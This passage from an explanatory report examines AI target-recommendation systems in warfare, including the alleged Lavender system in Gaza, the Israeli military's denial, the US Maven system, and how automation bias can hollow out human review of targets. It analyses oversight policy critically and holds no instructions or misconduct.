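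These two cases cannot show which failure is more common, because inquiries follow disasters. Hindsight also makes waiting look like the obvious choice. If the Patriot crew had faced a real anti-radiation missile, firing early might have saved their lives, and an inquiry might have criticised them if they had waited.

### AI that recommends targets

Patriot and Aegis dealt with objects that seemed to be approaching, whereas newer systems search intelligence and sensor data for people, vehicles and buildings to attack. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) explains that armed forces want AI to speed up operations and relieve people who have too much information to process. It also describes the systems as brittle, meaning that they can fail in surprising ways and an enemy can deceive them. This brittleness is a practical reason to keep people involved, but their involvement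 may become a formality if the AI produces targets faster than people can examine them.

The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said people often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

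If those figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and one reviewer could have gone through the entire list in just over 200 hours. Confirming that a target is male would reveal a mistake if the system had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

The Israeli military denied the allegations. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and its own directives. The two sides disagree about what Lavender does, but their accounts of human review could both be partly true, because the officers described what people did and the military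 described what they were required to do. There was a similar gap between rules and practice in Poland's job centres.

Kahn and colleagues later questioned the claim about review times, judging in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they argue that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. This is their reading of another news report, so it does not settle what happened. But if a commander accepts targets that the system rates as 80% likely to be militants, and its confidence is well calibrated, about one in five targets near that threshold will be wrong. A reviewer who only confirms that the score is high enough will approve them all, whether the review takes 20 seconds or an hour.

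The United States has also made targeting much faster. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, according to press reports they cite, Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and AI helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. These figures do not show how much of the saving came from reducing routine work, such as copying data between systems, and how much came from dropping checks that people used to make.

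US policy requires human judgement over the use of force. Under an international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states should train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. In May 2025, a draft from a United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons called for measures to detect and correct this bias. None of these provisions sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. The EU's legal duty of human oversight does not cover military systems.

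Kahn and colleagues' results for cadets are mildly encouraging, but an aircraft identification based on three visible features is much easier to check than a claim that a particular man belongs to an armed group. None of these sources reports how many AI-recommended targets reviewers rejected or how many wrong ones they missed. An army could estimate how many wrong targets reviewers miss by planting false ones among the recommendations during exercises, much as airports add fictional weapons to X-ray images.
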